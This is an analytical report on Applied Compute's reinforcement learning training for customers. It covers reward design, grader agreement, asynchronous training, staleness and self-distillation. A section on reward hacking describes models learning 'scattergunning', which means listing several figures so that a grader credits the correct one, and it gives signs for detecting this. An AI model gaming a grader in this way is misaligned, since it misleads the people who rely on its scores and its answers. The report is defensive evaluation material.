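With β = 1, which gives the F1 score, precision and recall count equally. Early versions trained this way flagged many harmless changes, which irritates programmers, so the team lowered β to 0.5 to favour precision. When β is 1, a model with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.53, the same as a model with 40% precision and 80% recall. When β is 0.5, the more precise model scores 0.67 and the other scores 0.44.

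The F-score describes performance over a whole set of cases, and averaging the scores of single cases gives a different number, so the team scored each rollout with a simpler approximation, ½P + R. This gives recall twice the weight of precision, even though the team wanted precision, because the weights follow the slopes of the F-score near the starting point. There, a small gain in precision raises the F-score R² ÷ (β²P²) times as much as an equal gain in recall. For that ratio to equal ½ when β is 0.5, the starting model's recall must have been only about 35% of its precision, so finding more of the bugs it missed was the faster way to a better score. The right weights change as recall catches up, but the team found that the slopes didn't move drastically and kept the weights fixed.

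In a second, shorter phase of training, the team added a penalty for slowness, based on how soon Cognition's internal testers moved on after starting a check. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) shows that about half of 538 checks were followed by another action within five seconds. Training for accuracy and speed together from the start had worked less well, because the model tended to become very fast and miss real bugs.

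Some problems came from the model's tools rather than the reward. Testers complained about false alarms that the model could have avoided by looking up a variable's definition, but it had no efficient tool for this. The team added one to both the product and the training setup, then retrained the model.

The model matched Opus 4.6 only on bugs from the same source as its training data. It was still far behind on bugs that Cognition had collected in its own code, which are closer to what a new customer would bring. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that the model's speed and low cost make up for it. Cognition has since released the model free in its Windsurf programming tool, where it promises the extra speed "while preserving accuracy". The result on Cognition's own bugs doesn't fully support that claim.

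Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has more than 1,250 tasks, each with source documents and a list of criteria. An answer passes only if it meets all the criteria. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports results on 180 tasks kept out of training. The trained model met more of the criteria than any other model tested, but it passed only about 23 of the 180 tasks, up from about 11.

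The team chose another AI model, GPT-5 Mini, as the grader because it was cheap and agreed with stronger models. The team started with more than 2,500 criteria and kept the roughly 95% on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus gave the same verdict. GPT-5 Mini matched that verdict more than 97% of the time, which shows that a cheap model can imitate expensive ones on the easier criteria. Neither company reports checking the grader against lawyers' judgments.

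The 97% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the leading models meet roughly nine in ten criteria on this benchmark, so a grader that passed everything might reach about 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the team also tried as a grader, reached 82% and may have done worse than passing everything would. Each test task has about 56 criteria, so a grader that errs on even 2% of them makes about one mistake per task. Wrongly failing a single criterion fails the whole task, so the 12.6% is much more sensitive to grading errors than the 91.3%.

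GPT-5 Mini apparently also supplied the reward during training. If so, the trained model, unlike its competitors, had been trained to score well with this grader. Grading the same answers with a different model, or having lawyers read a sample, would show whether that affected the results.

Applied Compute concludes that the gains "reflect real legal competence", and part of the evidence supports this. The model went from failing to passing 243 criteria because it became more exact, for instance by no longer rounding 1.9 to 2, and another 70 because it stopped inventing material. But it passed a further 185 because it learned to use its tools properly and always produce the requested document, which lawyers would also want but which isn't legal skill. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* largely repeats Applied Compute's account, so it adds little independent support. According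 to ZenML's *Post-Training Open-Weight Models for Long-Horizon Legal Agent Tasks*, Harvey built a legal model called Tenet over six months with partners that included Applied Compute, Fireworks, Baseten and Nvidia, so Tenet's results can't be credited to Applied Compute alone.

Mercor wanted to show that its expert-written data improves models. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) described a first training run on 874 tasks set in 50 simulated workplaces, none of which appear in Mercor's 480-task benchmark, APEX-Agents. A month later, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported a second run, which used almost 2,000 tasks and a newer base model to produce a model called Applied Compute: Small. This model ran code in 98% of its attempts, compared with 19% for the base model, and needed fewer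 steps. But it used four times as many tokens because it read large files in full.

The trained model and the base model ran in different harnesses, so their results aren't quite comparable. Mercor also wrote both the training tasks and the benchmark. The result therefore shows that the model learned to do Mercor's kind of task, but the model may not do as well on a law firm's files.

Mercor's later work makes it less clear how much Applied Compute contributed. In September, Mercor reported even larger improvements in *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) after training a larger open model, Qwen3.5-397B, with a different training system, SkyRL. It also released the full training script. The result suggests that good expert data can produce large gains without Applied Compute's platform, though it doesn't show that SkyRL is better, because the base models were different.

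There seems to be no published training result for Microsoft, although Applied Compute names it as a customer and Riley repeats this. Applied Compute quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on its home page, but only for his opinion that there should be as many models in the world as there are firms. The company has published slightly more about its work with Nvidia. In *Post-Training Collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026), it says it runs reinforcement learning trials on Nvidia's Nemotron models and tells Nvidia which reward designs "get hacked", but it gives no scores.

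Published training results exist for four of the eleven named customers. Applied Compute and its customers chose which projects to write up, and a customer whose model failed has little reason to announce it. The four cases are evidence that the method can work when a company has good experts, plenty of examples and an engineering team, but not of how often it works, what a typical customer gains or whether a rival would have done as well. A prospective buyer could ask Applied Compute how many projects it has started and how many ended with a model in production.

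### Reward hacking

A grader that checks for a correct statement can wrongly reward an answer that gives several alternatives. Suppose the furniture shop's grader checks whether the letter gives the right refund, $140. A model that is uncertain could write that the customer may receive $120, $140 or $160, depending on the circumstances. The grader awards the point because the letter includes the right figure, even though the customer can't tell how much they will receive. Training then makes such letters more common.

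Mercor calls this scattergunning and had to change its own benchmark because of it. Mercor (2026) reported in September that its researchers had hand-labelled 1,407 criteria from 337 attempts at APEX-Agents tasks. They used the labels to revise the AI judge's instructions until it gave no credit for criteria met by scattergunning, and tested the judge on labelled examples they had held back.

The February result came from the earlier judge, so the change may affect how to read it. Applied Compute: Small wrote final answers about three times as long as the base model's, averaging 1,956 tokens against 631. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues considered scattergunning at the time but thought the increase was too moderate to suggest it. They also noted that the base model often gave very short answers because it couldn't find the right files. That's a reasonable explanation, but scoring the old answers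 with the new judge would be a better test.

Outputs that grow longer during training can be a sign that the model is exploiting a loophole in the reward. If the reward keeps rising while experts' ratings of the same outputs stay flat or fall, that is close to proof. A sudden jump in the score is also worth checking, because models usually learn a difficult job gradually but can find a loophole abruptly. Other signs are a stock phrase that starts to appear in unrelated answers and a score that drops when a different grader reads the same answers.

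Someone has to read the rollouts to see what the model is doing. The highest-scoring ones are the most useful, because those that exploit a loophole will be concentrated there. If a clerk at the shop reads 50 of them and finds ten letters with three possible refunds, the team should stop the run, fix the grader and go back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared. Just penalizing long letters could teach the model to leave out things that customers need.

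### Checks before accepting a model

A buyer should first have experts judge new cases, preferably experts who didn't help build the grader. The experts should see the old and new systems' answers in random order, without knowing which system produced each answer. If the automated grader's scores show a large improvement but the experts can't see one, the buyer should believe the experts.

The next step is a live comparison, because real customers send things that nobody thought to include in a test set. The furniture shop could send a random tenth of its emails to the new model and count wrong refunds, complaints and cases that a clerk had to reopen. It should ask for the rates before and after, the number of cases and the margin of error. DoorDash's 30% figure would be far more useful with those details.

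The buyer should also compare the new model with the best closed model available on the day of the decision, giving the closed model carefully written instructions and the same tools. A comparison from the start of the project can quickly go out of date. In February, the top corporate law score on APEX-Agents was 26.6%. Mercor has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on the whole benchmark. The scores aren't directly comparable, partly because Mercor has revised the benchmark, but the February model no longer leads. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, an outside group's version of the test, is 59.1%, from Qwen4 Max, so the choice of version can also change the results considerably. The comparison should include the untrained base model too, so the buyer can tell how much the training added.

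Training on one job can make a model worse at others. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues tested Applied Compute: Small on two general exams. Its score rose 0.4 percentage points on one and fell 1.3 on the other, and neither change was statistically significant. In April, Mercor (2026) reported that the model had also improved on three benchmarks outside its training, covering tool use and professional work. These results are reassuring for that model, but Harvey's model got slightly worse in a few of the benchmark's 24 areas of law, including structured finance. Those areas had the fewest examples. A buyer should check results for each type of case and test the model on related jobs it may have to do. The furniture shop might check that its refund model can still answer a question in Spanish about delivery.

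Safety needs its own test, because a model can keep its exam scores and still become less safe. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. They used supervised fine-tuning on deliberately bad examples, so a model trained to correct menus is unlikely to go wrong in the same way. But a reward that can be gamed may also produce bad behaviour, and none of the four customer projects has a published safety test. The buyer can run the same tests on the base model and the trained one to check whether each refuses harmful requests, protects private data and ignores instructions hidden in a customer's email.

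## Running reinforcement learning on large open models

Once the furniture shop trusts its grader, it can start training. Each training step begins with a batch of refund emails. A program called the sampler runs the current model to make several rollouts for each email, and the grader scores them. A second program, the trainer, compares the scores of the rollouts for each email and adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. It then sends the new weights to the sampler, and the next step begins.

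Applied Compute runs this loop on models with up to 2.8 trillion weights. The arithmetic is the same as for a small model, but the hard parts are keeping many expensive processors busy and making sure that the sampler and the trainer are running the same model.

### One step in numbers

The usual way to compare rollouts is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, call the open-source standard. It gives each rollout an "advantage":

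advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts one refund eight times and gets it right twice. The two successful rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The trainer makes the tokens in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

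If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, but the shop still pays for the rollouts. When Chen and colleagues trained the open model GLM-5 on programming tasks, for 55% of the problems every attempt succeeded, and the model's average reward stayed flat. When the shop tests the base model, it should therefore set aside the emails that the model always or never gets right.

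A model learns more from a success when successes are rare. Goel and Li (2026), in *Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples*, calculate that if a model succeeds with probability *p*, one success is worth ((1 − *p*)/*p*)² failures. That is 81 failures at a success rate of 10%, and nine at a rate of two in eight. They measure each rollout's value as "leverage", which is (1 − *p*)/*p* for a success and *p*/(1 − *p*) for a failure. In the refund example, each success has a leverage of 3 and each failure has ⅓, so the two successes hold 6 of the group's total of 8. A trainer that needs only 60% of the leverage can skip all six failures. Training then takes less compute, so the team can use more of its processors for sampling.

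The calculation assumes that successes and failures give equally noisy signals. Goel and Li tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with about 2,000 maths problems and eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors (GPUs). Every run that used it scored at least as well as the ordinary runs. Goel and Li chart the speed-up but don't give an overall figure. The method needs pass-or-fail rewards, so it wouldn't directly suit Harvey's long lists of criteria. Xu, Savani and colleagues describe a similar method in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, in which they generate many rollouts and train on a selected few.

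### Why processors sit idle

In synchronous training, the trainer waits until the whole batch of rollouts is finished, and then the sampler waits for the trainer. Even a few slow rollouts can waste a lot of time. In their conference talk *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Garg and Li (2025) described asking a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for 32 answers to each of 40 arithmetic problems. About 99% of the answers were ready in 40 seconds, but the rest took another 80, so the GPUs spent two-thirds of the time working on about 13 of the 1,280 answers.

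Agents make this worse because they use tools and some tasks take far more steps than others. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, a single rollout took 7,500 seconds, just over two hours.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by giving the sampler and the trainer separate GPUs. The sampler puts each finished rollout in a queue and starts a new one. The trainer takes a batch from the queue, updates the weights and sends the new weights to the sampler, which switches to them even in the middle of a rollout. Garg and Li credit this design, PipelineRL, to Piché and colleagues.

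Asynchronous training was already common. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) had proposed separating generation from learning in *Asynchronous RLHF*, and Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes a free training framework that updates the sampler mid-rollout. According to the survey *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, nearly all the leading open-weight labs train asynchronously and report two to three times the throughput of synchronous training. *Recipe* (2025), the guide to verl, another free framework, reports a speed-up of 2.35 to 2.67 times for a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs.

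Garg and Li found a 60% speed-up in a simulation. They built the simulation partly because Applied Compute promises customers a model within days, so it must predict how long a run will take.

Their model for dividing a fixed number of GPUs between training and sampling has two conditions. First, the sampler should produce tokens about as fast as the trainer uses them. If a training GPU handles 10,000 tokens a second and a sampling GPU produces 6,000 (both figures are illustrative), eight GPUs balance at three for training and five for sampling. Second, the longest rollout must not span too many training steps. Suppose it has 16,000 tokens and takes 400 seconds, at 0.025 seconds per token. If a batch has 768 rollouts averaging 4,000 tokens, the three training GPUs need about 102 seconds per step, so the trainer updates the language model about four times during the longest rollout. If the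 team can tolerate only two updates, it needs a larger batch or a different division of GPUs.

### The price of learning from old rollouts

A rollout might begin under version 10 of the model, continue under versions 11 and 12, and reach the trainer at version 13. Its first tokens are then three versions old. This lag, called staleness, means the model is trained on tokens that its current version might no longer generate.

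The trainer can correct for the lag by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. If the old model gave a token a 20% chance and the current one gives it 30%, the token counts 1.5 times. But ratios multiply along a rollout. If every token's ratio is only 1.01, the product over 500 tokens is about 145, so one rollout can dominate the batch. Labs therefore cap extreme ratios or ignore the tokens that have them, which keeps training steadier but biases what the model learns.

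*Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* tested several of these corrections on small models, with rollouts 12 versions old. All of them eventually failed, although the one that uses the ratio for the whole rollout matched synchronous training once the batch size reached 64. Garg and Li took the tolerable amount of staleness as given and didn't explain how the company corrects for it.

Applied Compute has published more about predicting staleness. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, give a formula for its average. If the trainer is faster than the sampler,

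staleness ≈ C × M ÷ B + ρ

and if the sampler is faster,

staleness ≈ C × M ÷ (ρ × B) + (2q + ρ − 1) ÷ 2ρ

C is the number of rollouts in progress, B is the number in a batch, and ρ is the sampler's speed divided by the trainer's. M is the length of the longest rollout in a group compared with an average rollout, and q is the number of batches the queue can hold.

One of Dong and colleagues' test runs had 120 rollouts in progress, batches of 120, an M of 1.42 and a ρ of 0.67. The formula gives 1.42 + 0.67 = 2.09 versions, and the measured average was 1.92. They list a prediction of 1.95 for this run, perhaps because fewer than 120 rollouts were usually in progress. Even with the settings as printed, the formula is within about 0.3 of a version of the measured average for all six test runs.

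The formula leads to some practical advice:

- Keep the queue small. Cutting its capacity from two batches to one reduced staleness by 35% and barely changed the time per step.
- Let the trainer wait a little for rollouts, because that usually causes less staleness than letting finished rollouts pile up.
- Run fewer rollouts at once if staleness is too high. Going from 240 to 120 cut it by 39%, but each step took 29% longer.
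- Watch how uneven the rollouts are. Their average length doesn't affect staleness in the formula, but a few very long ones do.

Dong and colleagues also found that discarding rollouts that are too old mostly removes long ones, because long rollouts age more while the model is writing them. In their most uneven simulation, the strictest age limit cut the average length of the rollouts used for training from 1,354 tokens to 897. Under such a limit, a refund agent would train on fewer complicated cases, which are probably the ones the shop most wants it to learn. Dropping the oldest groups when the queue is full largely avoids this bias.

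This is careful work, but the real runs used Qwen3-8B on maths problems, with staleness below four versions. Waiting for tools also slows some agent rollouts without adding tokens, so a customer should measure M in seconds as well as tokens. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't predict how much staleness will harm a particular task.

Chen and colleagues trained larger models, and in two of their runs they allowed rollouts up to 16 versions old. In one of these, the sampler had three times as many GPUs as the trainer, but the trainer was still idle 30% of the time. In the GLM-5 run it was idle 74% of the time, partly because so many groups had identical scores and were useless for training. Chen and colleagues say Li's talk inspired their article and that Li gave them advice, but they used other companies' software. Applied Compute hasn't published comparable idle times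 for its large runs.

### When the sampler and trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, the sampler and the trainer can give the same token different probabilities. They use different kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU), which add numbers in different orders. The order matters because computers round numbers, as the slides *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch* explain. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

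The trainer can treat these differences as real changes in the model. *Defeating the trainer-generator* traces failed training to rounding noise that interferes with the limits on the probability ratio. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to another sub-network. According to *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, about 10% of these routing choices can differ even when the weights are the same. One remedy is to record the sampler's choices and reuse them in the trainer. Agarwal (2026), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, reports that this made training more stable at Periodic Labs. Agarwal also describes a faulty kernel that made the mismatch on Kimi K2 four times worse.

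The teams behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and TorchTitan, a training library, tested the effect by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice. In one run the sampler and trainer used different kernels, and in the other their arithmetic matched exactly. The mismatched run earned a lower reward over 100 steps, according to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*.

Applied Compute also advertises matching arithmetic, saying that its production service uses the same kernels, precision and sampling settings "used during training". This is useful because customers then get the model that the grader scored, instead of a compressed copy that might behave differently. But the claim doesn't mean that the sampler and the trainer match each other.

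In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how the company trains the model in bf16, a 16-bit number format, while the sampler stores most of the weights in about four bits each. The smaller format lets the sampler run on one or two machines instead of four. They found that the mismatch between the trainer and the sampler was about the same as with a 16-bit sampler, but they don't report how large it was in either case. The result would be less reassuring if the mismatch was already large with the 16-bit sampler.

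They suggest that K3 tolerates the smaller format because only 47% of the weights it uses for each token are stored that way, compared with about 97% for GLM-5.3. K3's makers also trained it to work with four-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onward, according to the cloud provider Hyperstack, which may also help. The result may therefore not hold for other models.

Combining a 16-bit trainer with a lower-precision sampler isn't unusual. vLLM's *Low Precision Training and Rollout* recommends an eight-bit sampler as the default for large mixture-of-experts models and lists the four-bit version as less mature. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, a rival to vLLM, has published four-bit recipes. In August 2026, vLLM's *IsoExec* introduced a public tool that makes the arithmetic it covers identical in the trainer and sampler. Fireworks, a competitor of Applied Compute, sells the same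 kind of matching as a managed service.

### Training Kimi K3

Feng and Bertoncini's post is the company's best evidence that it can train the largest open models. They trained a programming agent from K3 on Nvidia B300 GPUs and completed 50 training steps within a day, an average of less than half an hour per step. By then the agent had matched a model of about 300 billion parameters that had trained for several days.

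The main difficulty was memory. For each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, the system must keep a 16-bit weight, a more precise copy of that weight and two running averages that guide the updates. Together these take about ten bytes per parameter, so a full checkpoint is 28 terabytes. The 16-bit weights alone would fill 21 of the B300s, which have about 270 gigabytes of memory each.

Much of the saving came from rewriting one function in the model. The standard code kept six large intermediate results, which took more than 100 gigabytes on each GPU. The new code keeps only the function's input and recalculates the rest in small pieces, saving about 90 gigabytes. Another change moves the updates between the GPUs and the computer's main memory in pieces, which cuts the main memory needed by almost a third. Together, these changes reduced the GPUs needed for each copy of the trainer by about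 40%.

Saving a checkpoint of the model was also slow. At the speeds the team had seen on shared storage, one save would take 75 to 90 minutes, about as long as three training steps. Bypassing a temporary store in memory made saving 2.2 times faster on one storage system and 4.4 times faster on another. If those ratios hold for a checkpoint this large, a 90-minute save would take 20 to 41 minutes.

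The team also found a bug that silently corrupted rollouts. To save time, the sampler multiplied two sets of weights when it first loaded the model and stored the product. It kept using that product after new weights arrived during training, so part of the model was out of date. The team now recalculates the product after every weight transfer.

These are specific engineering results, and the memory savings agree with the sizes given for the model. The claim about learning faster is much harder to judge because Feng and Bertoncini don't name the task or the smaller model, or give a score, GPU count, tokens processed per second or cost. If K3 used ten times as many GPUs, finishing in a day could still have cost more. The company says on its product page that customers can "scale to thousands of GPUs", but it hasn't reported a GPU count anywhere near that for any of its published runs.

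### Full training or a small adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to train K3 because it trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Tinker used this method at launch. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter might add two thin tables, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, with about 131,000 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. The trainer needs precise copies and running averages only for the added numbers, so it uses far less memory and checkpoints are small.

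In July 2026, a month before Applied Compute's post, LMSYS (2026) trained K3 with reinforcement learning, using LoRA and public tools. In 12 hours, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics exam rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to 10 more correct answers. Still, LMSYS reports scores from before and after training, which Applied Compute doesn't.

Applied Compute offers full-parameter training, which can change every weight. This gives the model more capacity to learn and may help if the task is very unlike anything in its earlier training, but the company hasn't published a comparison with LoRA on the same task. Prime Intellect serves LoRA adapters, so a customer could try one there first. The furniture shop's agent has to learn one policy and a few tools, so the shop should probably start with an adapter and pay for full training only if the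 adapter stops improving too early.

### The customer's harness and rented sandboxes

Applied Compute lets customers train a model inside the harness they already use, with the same tools and instructions it will have in deployment. Modern harnesses can make this difficult by splitting one task into several conversations. For example, a harness might pass part of the task to a second copy of the model, or replace a long history with a summary when the model's context window fills up.

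According to Feng (2026), in *Scaling RL training in the age of multi-agent systems*, AC2 keeps all the conversations from one attempt together and gives them the same reward. The trainer weights each conversation by the number of tokens the model wrote, and ignores text from the customer or a tool. If the refund agent writes 3,000 tokens before summarising its history and 1,000 afterwards, the first conversation gets 75% of the weight and the second 25%.

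The method is simple and works with many kinds of harness, including the one used for Harvey's legal agent. Its weakness is that a shared reward doesn't identify which part went wrong. If a helper finds the correct delivery date but the main agent then refunds the wrong amount, training discourages both actions. With enough attempts, this should partly average out. Feng doesn't report how well the method works compared with alternatives.

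Each rollout also needs its own sandbox, such as a separate test copy of the shop's order system. Applied Compute rents these from Modal, a cloud company. Modal's *Scaling reinforcement learning at Applied Compute* (2026) says that training runs use thousands of sandboxes at once, often for one to three hours, and that some imitate services such as Salesforce and Slack. If the sandboxes start slowly, expensive GPUs sit idle. Modal says its sandboxes can start in under a second but doesn't report how busy Applied Compute's GPUs are.

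Chen and colleagues also used Modal in some of their experiments. When they tried 960 rollouts at once, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. The cause was a limit on their account, which Modal raised to fix the problem. The shop should test its sandboxes at full load before it reserves the GPUs. It should also exclude rollouts that fail because a sandbox crashed. Counting them as zeros will discourage actions that may have been good.

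### Who watches the run

Ari, the company's research agent, helps supervise runs. It watches the same measurements as the researchers, sends alerts on Slack and starts dozens of smaller agents to read rollouts. When a run ends, it automatically writes a report. It also keeps notes for later runs, such as which graders are unreliable.

Applied Compute says Ari "takes action even when you're offline" and can correct a run's settings and restart it. Ari was a little less independent in Sriram's example of a run with too many simultaneous rollouts, because the researcher stopped the run and asked for the cause before Ari relaunched it. A customer that lets Ari correct and restart runs overnight should limit how much it can spend and which settings it can change. Someone should also check Ari's notes, because one wrong note about a grader could affect every later run.

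Small trial runs are another way to find problems cheaply. In each trial for Nvidia, Applied Compute trains a model for one ability on its own system and reports how good the model became, how quickly it improved and which settings it used. Nvidia can then avoid paying for a full-scale run with a bad reward or an unstable setup. Neither company has said how well the trials predict the larger runs. Applied Compute also says it has custom Nemotron models in production for customers in areas including financial services and logistics. Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents* lists Applied Compute among the companies adopting the newest version.

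Mercor's later results with SkyRL suggest that Applied Compute's training methods are mostly common. A customer will run into the same failures on any system.

### Signs that a run is failing

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The reward stays flat and most groups have identical scores | The tasks are too easy or too hard | The success rate for each task |
| The trainer spends much of its time waiting | Too few sampling GPUs, a few very slow rollouts or slow sandboxes | How long rollouts spend writing and how long they spend on tools |
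| Staleness rises although nobody changed the settings | Rollouts have become more uneven, or the trainer has fallen behind | The longest rollouts and the size of the queue |
| The reward rises and then collapses, with extreme probability ratios | Rollouts are too old, or the sampler and trainer disagree | Staleness and mismatch just before the collapse |
| Requests pile up at the sampler | Too many rollouts at once | The number in progress |
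| Many rollouts end in tool errors | Sandboxes have run out of memory or reached an account limit | The sandbox logs |
| The automatic score rises but experts see no improvement | Reward hacking | The highest-scoring rollouts |

Old rollouts and mismatched arithmetic can both produce strange probability ratios. To tell them apart, the team can pause training, send the current weights to the sampler, and have the trainer and sampler calculate probabilities for the same text. Staleness can't explain any difference that remains. The team can then restart the sampler and load the same weights from a checkpoint. If the difference shrinks, the fault is probably in how the trainer sends its weights, as it was with Kimi K3. If it doesn't, the team can check the kernels and number formats next.

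## Learning from corrections when a task cannot be repeated

The furniture shop's agent refunds $160 for a scratched table. The next day a clerk reads the trace and notes that the customer had agreed to a $20 deduction, and that the agent should subtract agreed deductions before it pays. By then the customer has the money. Unless the shop rebuilds that order in its test system, it can't have the agent retry the same email, so it has only one failed attempt and the clerk's comment.

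Reinforcement learning can't use the comment directly, because it needs several scored attempts, and the model learns nothing if they all fail. Supervised fine-tuning needs a good answer to imitate, so the clerk would have to write out the whole refund, including every lookup. Even then, the model would learn only from the situations the clerk got into. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes this as the drawback of training on a teacher's examples. *Productionizing self-distillation methods* (Sallade and Scharfstein, 2026), Applied Compute's main account of the subject, says that a model's own output departs from the examples within a few tokens, and then the learning stops transferring.

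On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) uses the comment itself. The model processes its old answer twice, once with the clerk's comment and once without, and training moves the probabilities it gives without the comment toward those it gave with it. Distillation means training one model (the student) to match another (the teacher). Here both are the same model, but only the teacher is given the comment. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives three reasons for the method's popularity: it gives feedback on every token instead of one score per attempt, it needs no second model, and it trains the student on situations the student actually encounters.

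Sallade and Scharfstein recommend OPSD when a team already knows what the model does wrong and either can't repeat the task or can't turn the feedback, such as a lawyer's corrections to a contract, into a score. Applied Compute has used the method to reduce failed tool calls, teach models companies' internal formats and correct particular mistakes in long traces. Sallade and Scharfstein still prefer reinforcement learning for tasks that the model can repeat and a grader can check. They also say that getting from fixing known faults to making broader improvements is an open research problem.

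### From a comment to a change in the weights

The training software copies the trace and inserts the comment, or hint, into the copy. It then runs the model over both versions. At each token of the old answer, the model calculates how likely every possible next token is, without writing anything new. The software measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

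Applied Compute measures the difference with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. At one position in the answer it is

loss = Σ P(student) × ln(P(student) ÷ P(teacher))

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. The loss for the whole answer is the average over its positions. To save computing, the company includes only the student's 500 likeliest tokens at each position.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "160" and "140". The student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the hinted teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is

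0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. If training moves the student to 0.5 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.458 − 0.235 ≈ 0.22 nats. It reaches zero when the student gives 0.2 and 0.8, matching the teacher. Training therefore moves the student toward an 80% chance of the right refund, so a teacher that is often wrong even with the hint limits how good the student can get.

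This loss has no upper limit. If the teacher gave "160" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, the loss in the example would be about 5.9 nats, so a few extreme disagreements can dominate the loss for an answer. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), who introduced OPSD under that name in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, mainly used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of probabilities with their average. It is 0.28 nats for the original example and can never exceed 0.69.

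### The airline example and the three modes

Sallade and Scharfstein illustrate the method with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, working as an airline agent. A customer asks it to cancel all upcoming flights and offers a user ID. The model calls the reservation lookup tool without the required reservation ID, and the task scores zero.

The team inserted a description of the tool's required inputs just before the mistake and compared the model's token probabilities with and without this hint. Many of the differences were unrelated to the mistake, such as the hinted model favouring "I" where the original had "My". But the hinted model also favoured "_user" over "_reservation" in the tool's name, and "ask" over "call" elsewhere. These two differences lead away from the mistake, because the agent could look up the customer's record with the user ID or ask for the missing number.

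AC2 offers three ways to run this kind of training.

| Mode | What the model writes afresh | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored trace | Nothing | Traces and hints |
| One re-sampled turn | Only the turn that the hint is about | Traces and hints |
| Full replay | The whole task | A working environment, with hints that are fixed or that a judge model writes after each attempt |

The company usually starts with stored traces, to show a customer some improvement quickly, and then moves to the other two. Sallade and Scharfstein say it doesn't matter which harness produced a stored trace. The model that produced it may matter a good deal, though. If the furniture shop has been renting GPT-6 Astra and now wants to train an open model, training on Astra's old traces is not on-policy, because the open model didn't write them. The shop then loses part of the advantage over supervised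 fine-tuning. Re-sampling a turn partly solves this, because the open model writes at least that turn itself.

The best evidence for the stored-trace mode comes from *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises* (Denton, 2026), a conference talk by the company's head of platform research. Denton's team took a Qwen3.5 model that needed up to 80 turns to submit a fix for a software bug, and tried to teach it to submit before turn 40. They gave the teacher a hint that about three turns remained, that it tended to keep exploring, and that it should check its fix and submit. After training on stored traces, the model called the submission tool in about 60% of tasks, up from 22%. The share of its fixes that passed the tests stayed about the same.

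The old traces almost never included a call to the submission tool, so the model can't have learned to make the call by copying one. According to Denton, the hint shifted the reasoning before the call toward finishing. When the team let the current model write one new turn, the share of tasks with both a submission and a working fix rose more than it did with stored traces alone, though Denton didn't say by how much. This result would be expected if training on the model's own output matters.

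The result is useful, but the company chose the fault and tested on a public benchmark. A harness that counts turns could also have shown the model the same reminder at turn 37, without any training.

### Writing a useful hint

The easiest way to test a hint is to give the model the task with and without it. If the answer doesn't improve with the hint, Sallade and Scharfstein write, the model has nothing useful to learn from it.

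He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, turned the same comparison into a forecast. They gave Qwen3-8B programming problems with six kinds of extra context, such as error messages, general advice, or another attempt's solution. For each kind, they measured how much the context raised the model's accuracy before training, and then how much the model without the context improved after 50 steps of OPSD. The relationship was close to a straight line:

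improvement ≈ 1.49 × initial gap − 0.003

A hint that raises accuracy by four percentage points should therefore lead to a gain of about 5.7 points after training. The gain can exceed the initial gap because the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the teacher improves too. The line explained about 95% of the variation between the six contexts.

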